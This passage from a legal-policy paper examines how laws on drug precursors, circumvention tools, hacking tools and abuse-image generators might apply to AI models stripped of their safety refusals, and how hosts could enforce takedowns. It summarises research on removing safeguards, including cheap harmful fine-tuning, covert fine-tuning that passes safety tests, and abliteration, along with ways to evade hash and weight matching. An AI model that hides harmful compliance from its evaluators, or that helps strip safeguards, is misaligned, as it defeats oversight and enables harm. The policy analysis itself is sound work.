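| Hazardous training data | Some of it | Poorly | Sometimes | No |
| Fine-tuning service | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Model weights are the ingredient that becomes part of the finished product, as pseudoephedrine does, and they fail all four tests once a developer has published them. The developer can ask for a name before a download, but other people can get the same file from someone else's page. File size is easy to measure but does not indicate how dangerous a model is.

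Computing power resembles the "essential" chemicals of the 1988 act, which help make a drug but don't end up in it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that it is a good target for regulation because it is detectable and quantifiable, a supplier can withhold it, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. All of that is true of the computing power used to train a frontier model. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

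But the two-minute fine-tuning job described earlier needs only one such chip, and a home graphics card a tenth as fast would take 20 minutes. Computing power is hard for a modifier to get only when the model is very large. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte of memory, which requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few hobbyists own that many, so most people who wanted to strip the safeguards from such a model would have to rent them. But one person with access to the hardware could post the modified model for everyone else.

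Some hazardous data is worth controlling. Unpublished laboratory results on dangerous pathogens may be scarce, and a laboratory can decide who gets them, so controlling access would complement filtering such material out of the original training text. Data used to remove a model's refusals is harder to control, since anyone can write ten harmful examples, and Guo and colleagues removed refusals with 100 harmless ones. A list of forbidden data sets would be evaded, as lists of precursors are, because a modifier could have another AI model reword every example in an afternoon.

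The European concentration limit also wouldn't work for data. Diluted hydrogen peroxide is safer than the concentrated form, and concentrating it again takes some effort. Mixing ten harmful examples with 10,000 harmless ones doesn't offer the same protection, because a program can pick out the harmful ones in seconds.

The fine-tuning service is the closest match to the pharmacy counter, because a company that trains the model on its own servers sees the customer, the training file and the altered model. If the original weights are secret, the customer also needs the company for every later use of the altered model. These advantages weaken for open-weight models, because a customer the company turns away can fine-tune the model elsewhere.

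### Customer checks

A computing provider and a fine-tuning company know different things about their customers. The computing provider knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but usually does not look at what they run on them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Such a rule could expose someone building a powerful model from scratch, but it would miss almost all stripping, because stripping looks like any other small job.

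Requiring identification from everyone who rents a chip for a few minutes would burden students and small businesses and probably catch nobody, since someone modifying a model can give a real name and a plausible reason. Checks make sense for customers who rent computing power above a high threshold, because there are few of them and the stakes are greater.

A fine-tuning company can and needs to do more. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, by submitting ten harmful examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. Screening the training file would catch crude attempts like that, but it would miss harmless examples that accidentally weaken the model's refusals, so the company should also test the altered model.

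Halawi, Wei and colleagues showed in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024) that a determined customer could get past checks on both the training data and the altered model. Each training example looked innocent, and the altered GPT-4 passed ordinary safety tests, but it followed harmful instructions 99% of the time when they were written in a code it had learned. Records would still help an investigator after an incident, and the company could end that customer's access.

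The rules for chemical sellers are a useful starting point for a statute:

| Duty of a chemical seller | Version for a fine-tuning company |
|---|---|
| Identify the buyer and keep a record for two years | Verify the customer and keep the results of safety tests for two years |
| Ask business customers about the intended use | Ask what the model is for and compare the answer with the training file |
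| Report suspicious transactions | Report files that train a model to give usable help on the listed subjects |
| Refuse people the government has named | Suspend named customers, who can appeal |
| Use the logbook only for enforcement and recalls | Use the customer's files only for these checks |
| Immunity for good-faith disclosure to police | The same |

A training file is much more revealing than a logbook entry. It might contain medical notes or a firm's internal messages, so a duty to store every file for two years would create a new risk. Keeping the test results and a digital fingerprint of the file would be a fair compromise. If investigators later found the file on a suspect's computer, they could use the fingerprint to confirm that the company had processed it.

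The report should also go to an official who can judge it. Companies that fear a penalty for missing a bad customer will tend to report many harmless biology students and security researchers, and officials can't follow up thousands of weak leads. Penalizing companies only when they knowingly fail to report would reduce the incentive to over-report.

### Why quantity limits transfer worst

Limits on pseudoephedrine purchases work, to the extent they do, because making methamphetamine takes more of the drug than treating a cold. With AI, the reverse is often true. Removing a model's safeguards may take less computing and less data than training the same model to answer questions about a business's products.

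A monthly limit on the chip time that unregistered customers can rent could not block people who strip safeguards from models without also blocking ordinary customers. A limit of ten hours would inconvenience many small companies, yet at two minutes a job it would still let someone strip 300 models the size of the 8-billion-weight Llama. Preventing even one such job would require a limit below two minutes, which would stop nearly all ordinary fine-tuning.

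A cap on how many copies of a modified model anyone may keep would also not reduce the supply. A producer can sell an ounce of methamphetamine only once, but someone who strips the safeguards from one model can supply a million people from a single copy.

### Why the purpose test transfers best

A purpose test does not depend on scarcity or on counting copies. It also suits a technology with many lawful uses, since a security team and a bomb-maker can both use the same model stripped of its safeguards. It does not need updating each time somebody finds a new method, which was the problem with the rules on both bump stocks and designer precursors.

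The objective part of the test needs new wording for AI models, because a limit on "quantities" does little when people can copy a model for free. A drafter could replace "types and quantities" with the model's abilities and the access its holder gives to it. A person could then hold or supply a model that gives usable help on the listed subjects only if the purpose is permitted and the model's abilities and the access to it fit that purpose.

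A security company might keep a stripped model on its own servers and use it to write attack code against its clients' systems, with their permission. The purpose is lawful, and access is limited to what that purpose requires. If the company posted the same model on a public page, access would be too broad, because testing a few clients' systems doesn't require giving the model to strangers. Abliteration.ai would be a harder case, because its intended customers have a permitted purpose but its weak identity checks allow much wider access than that purpose requires.

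This wording would be hard on people who publish stripped models because they sincerely believe in open access to information. Only public release serves that purpose. A drafter has to decide whether general openness counts as a permitted purpose. If it does, the ban on publishing would prohibit almost nothing. It would be better to permit openness as a purpose below the capability threshold, where the added risk is small, and exclude it above.

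### Proving what someone intended

The obvious objection is that purpose can't be observed. A modifier can always claim to be a researcher, and a prosecutor must disprove that claim beyond reasonable doubt.

American drug law has dealt with the same objection for decades. It is a crime to possess a listed chemical intending to make a drug, and also to possess or distribute one "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe," that someone will use it to make a drug. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Controlled Substance—Possession or Distribution of Listed Chemical*, defines the lesser standard, reasonable cause to believe, as knowing facts that would lead a reasonable person in the same position to conclude that the chemical was for making drugs. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the defendant knew the chemical was on a government list.

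The jury must also consider the defendant's knowledge and sophistication. A wholesaler with 20 years in the trade may recognize a suspicious order that a new clerk would miss. In an AI case, a jury could convict an engineer at a fine-tuning company but, on the same evidence, acquit a volunteer who helps run a small hosting site. This is reasonable, although it makes trials less predictable.

Prosecutors usually prove purpose from conduct. In a drug case, the evidence might be repeated purchases just under the limit at several stores, false names, or customers who pay far above the normal price. In an AI case, the advertising and saved conversations that help prove knowledge could also help prove purpose, as could test results showing that the modifier checked the model's answers on nerve agents and then published the model. Under the objective part of the purpose test, a court can also compare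 the claimed purpose with the model's abilities and the people who could use it, without having to infer what anyone was thinking.

Some guilty people would still escape. A careful modifier could strip a model's safeguards, say nothing about why, and share it with a few people who keep no messages. A strict ban would catch that person if anyone found the model, but it would also catch the police trainer and the researcher. Whether a strict ban is worthwhile depends on the penalty. A court that can impose years in prison should have to find a harmful purpose, or at least reasonable cause to believe that a recipient had one. A civil order to take a model offline should require only that the access given doesn't match the stated purpose.

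## Exempting research and speech: laws against circumvention and hacking tools

A strict ban on stripped models would also cover police trainers and safety researchers, so its drafter has to decide whom to exempt. Legislatures have made that decision for circumvention tools, which are software and devices for getting past a technical protection. The banned tool is often just code, and Americans who publish code can argue that the First Amendment protects it as speech.

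### Tools for breaking digital locks

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects the digital locks that companies put on films, games and software. Section 1201 forbids circumventing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids "trafficking" in tools that defeat these locks or locks that prevent copying. Trafficking includes giving a tool away.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, a tool is illegal if it is "primarily designed or produced for the purpose of circumventing" a lock, if it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use other than to circumvent" one, or if the seller, or someone working with the seller, markets it for that use.

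A harmless second use protects a toolmaker less here than under the federal wording on gun parts, which covers a single part only if it is "solely and exclusively" for conversion. Applied to AI software, the tests would give mostly sensible results:

| Test | Abliteration program | Fine-tuning software | Toolkit for studying a model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed mainly to remove refusals | Yes | No | No |
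| Little other commercial use | Yes | No | **Possibly** |
| Marketed for removing refusals | Usually | Only if the maker advertises it that way | Only if the maker advertises it that way |

The word "commercially" causes the problem in the last column. A toolkit may have hundreds of academic users and no commercial ones, so a court could find that it has no commercially significant use except stripping. An AI law should count research as a significant use.

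Section 1201 itself probably does not cover stripping refusals from an open-weight model. A lock counts under the section only if people need the copyright owner's authority "to gain access to the work." Anyone can download an open-weight model and read all its weights without removing its refusals, because refusals affect what the model writes, not who can open the file. The weights may not be copyrightable either, which also weakens model licenses.

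### What researchers got from the DMCA

Congress wrote several exceptions into section 1201, including ones for law enforcement, making programs work together, encryption research and security testing. An encryption researcher must have obtained the work lawfully and tried in good faith to get permission. Courts also consider the researcher's training and whether the researcher published in a way that advanced knowledge or helped infringers. A security tester needs authorization from the owner or operator of the computer.

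Those conditions left researchers at legal risk. In 2001 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, withdrew a conference paper about flaws in the music industry's anti-copying technology after a trade group warned that publishing it could lead to action under the DMCA. The group later said it had not meant to sue, and Felten's team presented the paper that August. The exception is little help to researchers deciding whether to publish, because it depends on how a court will weigh several factors.

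Criminal liability is narrower, since prosecutors must prove a willful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain. In 2002 a jury acquitted ElcomSoft, a Russian company that had sold a program for unlocking e-books. A similar limit in an AI law would protect most academics, but also any hobbyist who posts models with their safeguards removed for free.

The Librarian of Congress can add exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Exemptions lapse after three years unless the Librarian renews them. They cover only the act of circumvention, so an exemption may let a security researcher break a lock, but it doesn't let anyone sell them the tool.

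In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption that would have let people get past access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias and share their findings and methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Supporters also wanted it to cover research on other harmful outputs, such as sexually explicit ones.

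Shira Perlmutter, then the Register, recommended against it that October. She accepted that research into trustworthy AI matters but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. She attributed the harms the researchers described to "third-party control of online platforms" rather than to section 1201, as quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, had taken a different view.

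Perlmutter's reason was fairly good as applied to copyright law. A researcher who probes a company's chatbot mainly risks losing their account, and a copyright exemption would not stop the company from closing it. But a conversion law for AI would itself be the obstacle, and its drafter could not tell researchers to seek a remedy elsewhere. Several generations of models would also come out during a three-year wait for an exemption, so the exemption has to be in the statute from the start.

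### Hacking tools and intent

Security testers use much the same software as criminals. A program that guesses passwords can help a company find weak ones or a thief break in. Laws on hacking tools therefore rely heavily on the person's intent.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires countries to make it a crime to produce, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for committing certain computer offenses, if the person intends someone to use it that way. The article exempts authorized testing or protection of a computer system. Countries may opt out of most of the article, but not its ban on trade in passwords and similar access data.

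The treaty's drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would rarely be able to prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every tool a criminal might use, because guilt would then have depended on intent alone. They settled on tools made "primarily" for crime, and expected this to exclude most tools that also have legitimate uses.

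Britain relies more heavily on intent. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, applies to any "article," including a program or data in electronic form. It is an offense to make, adapt or supply one intending it for use in a computer crime. It is also an offense to supply one believing such use is likely. The maximum sentence is two years.

The belief offense worried security professionals, because anyone who posts a password-guessing program on a public site may well expect some strangers to misuse it. In response, the Crown Prosecution Service advised prosecutors to consider, among other things, whether people widely use the tool for lawful purposes. Germany's constitutional court addressed a similar worry in 2009, when it dismissed complaints against a new offense on hacking tools because it held that the offense did not cover programs that merely could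 be misused.

Model weights are data in electronic form, so section 3A could already apply to someone who posts a model stripped of its safeguards, intending others to write malicious software with it. It would not apply if they intended others to build a bomb, because it covers only computer crimes. A drafter could keep the structure and add other harms. The offense based on belief would work badly for models, since someone who gives a model to 10,000 strangers can hardly deny believing that one of them is likely to misuse it, whether or not its safeguards are in place.

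### AI models made for abuse images

Britain has gone furthest in applying this kind of law to AI models. Offenders fine-tune ordinary image generators on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the resulting models. British law already covered the images but not the fine-tuned models, according to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, and the percentage rise in the factsheet implies 13 the year before.

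Section 72 of the Act makes it an offense to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for use in creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the wording covers model weights, adapters and websites. The maximum sentence is five years. The offense was still not in force in late August 2026.

The government says the offense will not criminalize AI developers, but the text contains no exemption for them. The words "for use" protect them, since a company that trains a general image model has not made it for creating abuse images. Courts have not yet interpreted the phrase, and someone could argue that it refers to what a model can do rather than what its maker wanted.

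People charged with possessing or supplying a model have a defense if they can prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. An AI law that followed *Staples* would instead put the burden of proof on the prosecutor, which seems right for stripped text models because people hold them for many lawful reasons.

Police, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have their own legal defenses, but university researchers and AI companies do not. Because a company may need to test whether its model can produce abuse images in order to prevent it, the government added a power for ministers to authorize testing. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the minister responsible, Hanson (2025), wrote that the power also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Authorizing named organizations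 is safe for material this harmful, because almost nobody has a lawful reason to hold a model that produces it. The same approach would work poorly for text models stripped of their safeguards, which many researchers need.

### Bans on "nudify" tools

A separate British offense, in force since June 29, 2026, covers tools that make fake nude pictures of real people. Anyone who makes, adapts or supplies such a tool faces up to three years in prison, but the offense does not cover possession. Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was for that use, and they do not have to prove what the maker intended. The maker has a defense if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from creating images without consent. The Home Office issued guidance to police on the offense in October.

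This may be the nearest thing in force to a ban on stripping safeguards from AI models. Suppose someone takes an image generator that refuses to undress people, removes the refusal and advertises the result as unrestricted. The advertisement helps show what the tool is for, and removing the safeguard makes it very hard for them to prove they took "all reasonable steps". Someone who removes the safeguard privately for a study and shares nothing has still adapted a tool, so they would have to rely on the reasonable-person test.

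The European Union is taking a similar approach. In May 2026, negotiators for its parliament and governments agreed to amend the AI Act to ban AI systems for creating child abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The agreed ban, which applies from December 2, also covers putting a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. It therefore covers a general-purpose generator with no safeguards, even if its maker never advertised it for this use.

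California's AB 621, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, uses civil liability against services whose primary purpose is making sexually explicit fakes and against the companies that keep them running. If such a company receives evidence of what its customer does and is still supplying it 30 days later, the law presumes that the company knew.

The rules differ in what prosecutors or plaintiffs must show about the item and the person:

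| Law | The item | The person | Room for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMCA section 1201 | Meets any of three tests | Willful and for gain, if the charge is criminal | Listed exceptions and three-yearly exemptions |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Primarily for computer crime | Intends criminal use | Authorized testing |
| UK section 3A | Any program or data | Intends criminal use, or believes it likely | None stated |
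| UK abuse-image offense | Made or adapted for that use | Knowledge presumed for possession and supply, unless disproved | Testers whom ministers authorize |
| UK nudify offense | A tool for fake intimate images | Judged by a reasonable person | Reasonable steps, or authorized testing |

### Is code speech?

American courts first considered whether code is speech in cases about encryption. In the 1990s two professors, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, challenged export rules that restricted them from publishing encryption programs online. Appeals courts sided with both, reasoning that programmers exchange ideas through source code, the version of a program that people can read. The court later withdrew its decision in Bernstein's case. In Junger's case, the court compared code to a musical score, which communicates even though most people can't read it.

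*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) applied that reasoning to a circumvention tool. Film studios sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, for posting a program that unlocks DVDs. The appeals court in New York accepted that code exchanged between programmers is speech, including object code, the compiled version meant for computers. It still upheld section 1201, because the law restricted the program for what it did to a DVD and not for any idea it conveyed. The court therefore applied *intermediate scrutiny*, under which a rule survives if it serves a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

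The most recent appeals ruling concerns files for printing guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let a 3D printer make a plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not registered or licensed gun manufacturers. The company sued, and the appeals court ruled against it on February 12, 2026.

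In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel that code is not automatically speech. A publisher must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score, because playing music is always expressive while a program may only operate a machine. Being able to teach something doesn't make code speech either, since robbing a bank can also teach people how to rob one. A court should consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what, if anything, it conveys.

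The panel did not decide whether gun files are speech. The company's complaint mixed printable designs with text files about firearms law and never explained which files did what, and the company declined a chance to rewrite it. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) therefore overstates the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the decision improved technology companies' chances of protection, since it confirmed that some code qualifies.

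The company also argued that the statute was too vague, because a file that "may be used" to print a gun might be useless to a less skilled programmer. Krause answered that the law covers a narrow class of files, and that whether a file can make a printer produce a gun is a question of fact. This reasoning helps drafters of AI rules, because whether a model gives usable help with nerve agents is also a question of fact, and a published test would make it easier to answer.

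Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more." New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to, and the state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The justices have not said whether they will hear the case.

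### Are published weights speech?

No appeals court appears to have ruled on model weights. One argument for protecting them is that researchers learn from them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that refusals in each of 13 open chat models depended on one pattern of internal activity. The researchers could find this only because they could inspect and change the models. People who modify a model may also be making a political point, as with a Chinese model altered to discuss Tibet.

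Opponents reply that almost nobody reads weights, and that people who download them typically run the file. Under Krause's factors, that looks more like operating a machine than exchanging ideas. Someone who publishes a stripped model with a paper explaining the change would have a better claim than someone who posts only the file.

A stronger argument for protection concerns what the model writes. A printing press isn't speech, but the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper in 1983 because burdening the means of publishing burdens the press. A ban on models that will discuss certain subjects might be open to the same objection. At an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The case then settled, so it decided little.

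This argument is a problem for the behavioral test, which identifies forbidden models by the subjects they write about. A court could treat that as regulating content and apply *strict scrutiny*, a standard few laws survive, which requires a compelling interest and the narrowest workable rule. But in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching skills to designated terrorist groups even though the ban restricted speech based on its content. Federal law also makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb, intending that they use it for a violent federal crime.

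How a rule would fare depends on which view the courts adopt. These are rough predictions:

| Rule | Weights are not speech | Weights are speech, restricted for what they do | Weights have full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a model with intent that someone commit a crime | Survives | Survives | Probably survives |
| Publishing a model that gives usable help with mass-casualty weapons | Survives | Probably survives | Uncertain |
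| Publishing any stripped model | Survives | Doubtful | Fails |
| Possessing any stripped model at home | Survives | Doubtful | Fails |
| Releasing weights without government approval | Survives | Doubtful | Almost certainly fails |
| Publishing a paper on how to strip a model | Doubtful | Fails | Fails |

The row on government approval matters most for the pending federal bills, because courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before publication, such as the license in Bernstein's case. A drafter who can't predict the Supreme Court's answer should put the intent offense, the capability rule and any approval requirement in separate sections, so that a court can strike one down and leave the others.

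### Which exemptions a rule on stripping needs

Four groups have a good claim to an exemption, and each exemption has an obvious abuse.

| Exemption | What it must allow | Likely abuse | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Stripping a model to measure what it can supply | A public download page marked "for research only" | Share copies only with people whose purpose the tester has checked |
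| Interpretability, the study of how models work internally | Removing a refusal to find out what caused it | Publishing dangerous weights as an attachment to a paper | Publish the method and results; above the capability threshold, keep the weights back |
| Defense, including cybersecurity, policing and content moderation | Writing attack code or simulating an attacker | Selling access to anyone who claims to be a defender | Verify customers and limit the subjects to what their work needs |
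| Private study | Altering and running a model on one's own computer | Preparing a crime, or collecting models to pass on | The exemption ends when the person shares the model or has a harmful purpose |

The exemptions should cover supply as well as possession. Sokhansanj's study of 20 modified models depended on other people having posted them. A researcher who may hold a stripped model but can't lawfully get one is in the same position as the DMCA's security researchers. A limited right to pass copies to other exempt people would solve this without keeping the copies public.

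Researchers should not need the developer's permission, because developers have an interest in preventing studies that embarrass them. Requiring a university post or a degree would be nearly as bad, because it would exclude independent researchers and trainers like Guézennec but admit a bad actor with a laboratory job. Conditions on conduct, such as keeping the model offline and writing down the purpose beforehand, are harder to fake, and anyone can meet them.

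The interpretability exemption is the hardest to limit. Abliteration grew out of research like that of Arditi and colleagues, and a competent programmer can learn from their paper most of what is needed to remove refusals from many models. Banning such papers would almost certainly be unconstitutional, and it would deprive developers of research on how fragile their safeguards are. A drafter has to accept that the method will be public and focus the law on the weights of the few models that would be dangerous without their refusals.

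Below the capability threshold, the law should be most lenient toward private study, because one person running a small stripped model at home adds little danger and finding such people would mean searching personal computers. Above the threshold, the statute could require anyone who keeps a stripped copy to store it securely, because a copy stolen from a careless student is as useful to a thief as one stolen from a laboratory.

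## Enforcing a ban when copies cost nothing

Once a ban on publishing stripped models passes, officials have to find the copies and get them taken down. Most copies are on the pages of users who didn't remove the safeguards themselves but made compressed versions of the stripped models.

### Originals and copies

The fullest account of this trade is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which 10a Labs published in September 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had posted. They then used GPT-5 to sort the resulting 17,727 candidate pages by type.

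There were 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original. At least 1,055 accounts made originals and at least 1,011 made copies, but the two groups overlapped by only 24%. The people who make copies seem to have no arrangement with the modifiers. Some take requests from users, and the busiest account, mradermacher, has handled about 3,000 request threads.

If every host deleted all 3,471 originals on the same day, 8,164 copies would remain, an average of 2.35 per original. About 70% of the pages would still be up.

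Closing the accounts that make the most copies would remove more pages. Three of them made 4,205 copies, or 52% of the total.

| Action | Accounts affected | Pages removed | Pages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every original | At least 1,055 | 3,471 | 8,164 |
| Delete the copies made by the three largest repackagers | 3 | 4,205 | 7,430 |
| Do both | More than 1,000 | 7,676 | 3,959 |

An order should name pages rather than whole accounts. One of the three accounts holds more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of them are compressed copies of stripped models. Another account has disappeared from Hugging Face since the researchers collected their data. They report that further copies of its 936 copies remain elsewhere, but they do not count them.

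Page counts may exaggerate how much the copies matter. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj found that pages labeled as compressed made up 47.5% of the sample but only 10.1% of downloads. This suggests that deleting originals would hurt users more than the table implies. But the 10.1% is probably too low, because mradermacher, which mostly makes compressed copies, accounted for 21.5% of all downloads in the same data.

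Modifiers can also replace what a host deletes. Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of its internals. Then a free program made it possible with one command, and modifiers went from making about 89 originals a month to about 338. At that rate, they would replace all 3,471 originals in a little over ten months.

### Which models people strip, and what they build

Most of the stripped models are derived from a few model families. About 57% come from Western originals and 38% from Chinese ones, and the rest come from other countries or have no clear origin. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the total, with Llama making up 52% of the Western group and Qwen 80% of the Chinese group. The Chinese share of new pages rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has stayed near half since. 10a Labs attributes the rise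 to Qwen's popularity, not to a preference for Chinese models.

The researchers picked the 1,643 GitHub applications mentioned earlier from 44,705 candidates. They labeled 411 of them, a quarter, malicious because their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that requires a model without safeguards. One developer published a general hacking assistant and a malware generator built on the same stripped model. The malicious label describes an application's design and does not show that anyone used it to commit a crime.

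Dolphin, one family of stripped models, powers 30% of the applications. About 43% mention Ollama, a program that downloads a model from its own registry and runs it with a single command, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. A takedown that covered only Hugging Face would therefore leave the most convenient source, Ollama's registry, available.

### Host sites

A host can see a model's name, description, files, download count and uploader's account, but not what people do with the model after downloading it. Uploaders can evade searches of names and descriptions by choosing bland ones.

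Hosts already have their own rules. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* forbids projects that encourage the use of AI to make child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub judges a project by its configuration, marketing, documentation and links, which is close to the purpose test in chemical weapons law. Hugging Face requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that a model could generate child abuse or pro-terror material, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. Neither rule covers fraud.

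Enforcement is patchy. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models that break the site's policy and were made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities.

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act provides that a website is not the publisher or speaker of information somebody else supplies, so people generally cannot sue the site over it. In September 2024 a federal judge relied on it to dismiss the government's suit against eBay over defeat devices that others sold on its site. The judge also held that eBay had not itself sold or offered the devices, according to the National Law Review. Sidley's *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay* reports that the government began an appeal and then dropped it.

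In a second defeat-device case, the defendant is more like a model host. EZ Lynk sold a device that plugs into a truck, along with a cloud service where other people shared tunes, including ones that disable emission controls. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* calls it a type of app store. The trial judge held that section 230 protected the company. In August 2025 the appeals court in New York disagreed, because the government had alleged that EZ Lynk "directly and materially" contributed to the illegal tunes.

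The government alleged that EZ Lynk did more than store tunes. According to Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025), EZ Lynk had previewed the system for at least two makers of such tunes before launch and ran a support forum with one of them. McBrien's *Sanity Prevails* (2025) adds that the company's patent application mentioned defeating emission controls. No court tested these claims because the two sides ended the case in July 2026 (Pickup Truck Talk, *DOJ Drops EZ Lynk Diesel Tuner Lawsuit After 5-Year Legal Fight*, 2026).

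By this reasoning, a site that merely stores stripped models is probably immune, but one that helps modifiers develop them or advises users on getting past refusals might not be. The Supreme Court has shown little interest in narrowing the immunity. It declined to review a ruling for Amazon in November 2025 (Robertson, 2025, *US Supreme Court leaves intact Section 230 immunity for false e-commerce listings*) and one for X in May 2026 (Mealey's, 2026, *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA*).

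Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, and Congress can write exceptions to it. But it overrides conflicting state laws, so a state-law claim against a host for storing someone else's model would probably fail. A state legislature should therefore aim its rule at those who modify or sell models.

Australia has gone further by regulating "model distribution platforms." The *Designated Internet Services* industry standard (2024), a binding rule from the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, requires these platforms to have terms that make uploaders take steps against a model's use for child abuse or pro-terror material. Pro-terror material includes instructions for carrying out a terrorist act. A platform must enforce those terms when it learns of a breach. It must also act, for instance by limiting access to a model, when it learns that someone has used the model for such material.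 The rule applies wherever the platform is based, as far as it serves Australians.

Hugging Face's upload rule exists because of this standard. After eSafety raised concerns, the company changed its terms in late 2025, and it risks penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it does not enforce them, according to eSafety. The standard's weak point is that a platform must act on a misused model only after it learns of the misuse, which it usually cannot see. The standard also requires systems that deter misuse, but model platforms, unlike other services, do not have to scan for known material.

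Britain treats hosts similarly under its new offense on abuse-image generators. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a host commits no offense by storing a model if it did not know what the model was and removes it promptly on finding out. A drafter could copy that rule for stripped text models, but would need to define what counts as knowing. An official notice with test results attached could reasonably count, since a label such as "abliterated" does not show how dangerous a model is.

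### Why matching a file's fingerprint fails

Hosts find known abuse images partly by fingerprint, and they could use a fingerprint called a hash to find exact copies of a banned model. A hash is a short string that a program computes from the whole file. Identical files always give the same hash, but changing even one bit gives a hash that looks completely unrelated, so an altered copy would not match.

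Compression changes nearly everything in the file. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, and one of them is 0.2371. A 4-bit version allows only 16 possible values for each weight in a group, perhaps spaced 0.05 apart, so the compression program stores 0.25 instead. Doing this for every weight shrinks the file from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. The model still answers much the same way, but its hash no longer matches the original's.

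One stripped model can have dozens of hashes. Repackagers use at least five formats, and if each came in four levels of precision, a blocklist would need 20 entries for that model alone. An uploader who slightly changes a single weight gets a file that is not on the list.

British border officers face a milder form of this problem. They can scan a phone for abuse images in about 15 seconds, but according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the scan finds only files already in the police database.

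Rounding leaves each weight close to its old value, so a host could expand the compressed file and check whether its weights roughly match the original's. But a modifier can make this check fail by reordering the model's internal units, which moves the weights without changing the model's answers.

Testing behavior avoids both tricks. Running the earlier 1,000-request test on an 8-billion-weight model, with 500-token answers, takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 20 seconds on the chip assumed earlier. Testing all 11,635 originals and copies would take under three days if each were that size, and would cost about $200 at $3 an hour. Loading the files and grading the answers would add to the cost, perhaps several times over, but a large host could still afford it.

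Because uploaders can give a model an ordinary name to hide what it does, the host would have to test every model that can hold a conversation. Testing even 2 million models of that size would take about 460 days of chip time, or roughly $33,000, not counting loading and grading. The test would still miss encrypted files and models trained to misbehave only after a secret phrase.

### Gated downloads

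A host or developer can require users to log in, give a name and accept terms before downloading. This shows who first asked for the file, but not who gets a copy that somebody posts elsewhere.

No general law in the United States or the European Union requires a gate on text models. Gates would suit the researchers and police trainers whom a ban should exempt, since they have reason to identify themselves, but a gate is a poor way to contain a model that has already been public. Hugging Face's terms give every user a permanent license to content in public repositories, according to ConductAtlas, so an uploader who later adds a gate cannot withdraw permission from people who already have copies.

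### Hosted services

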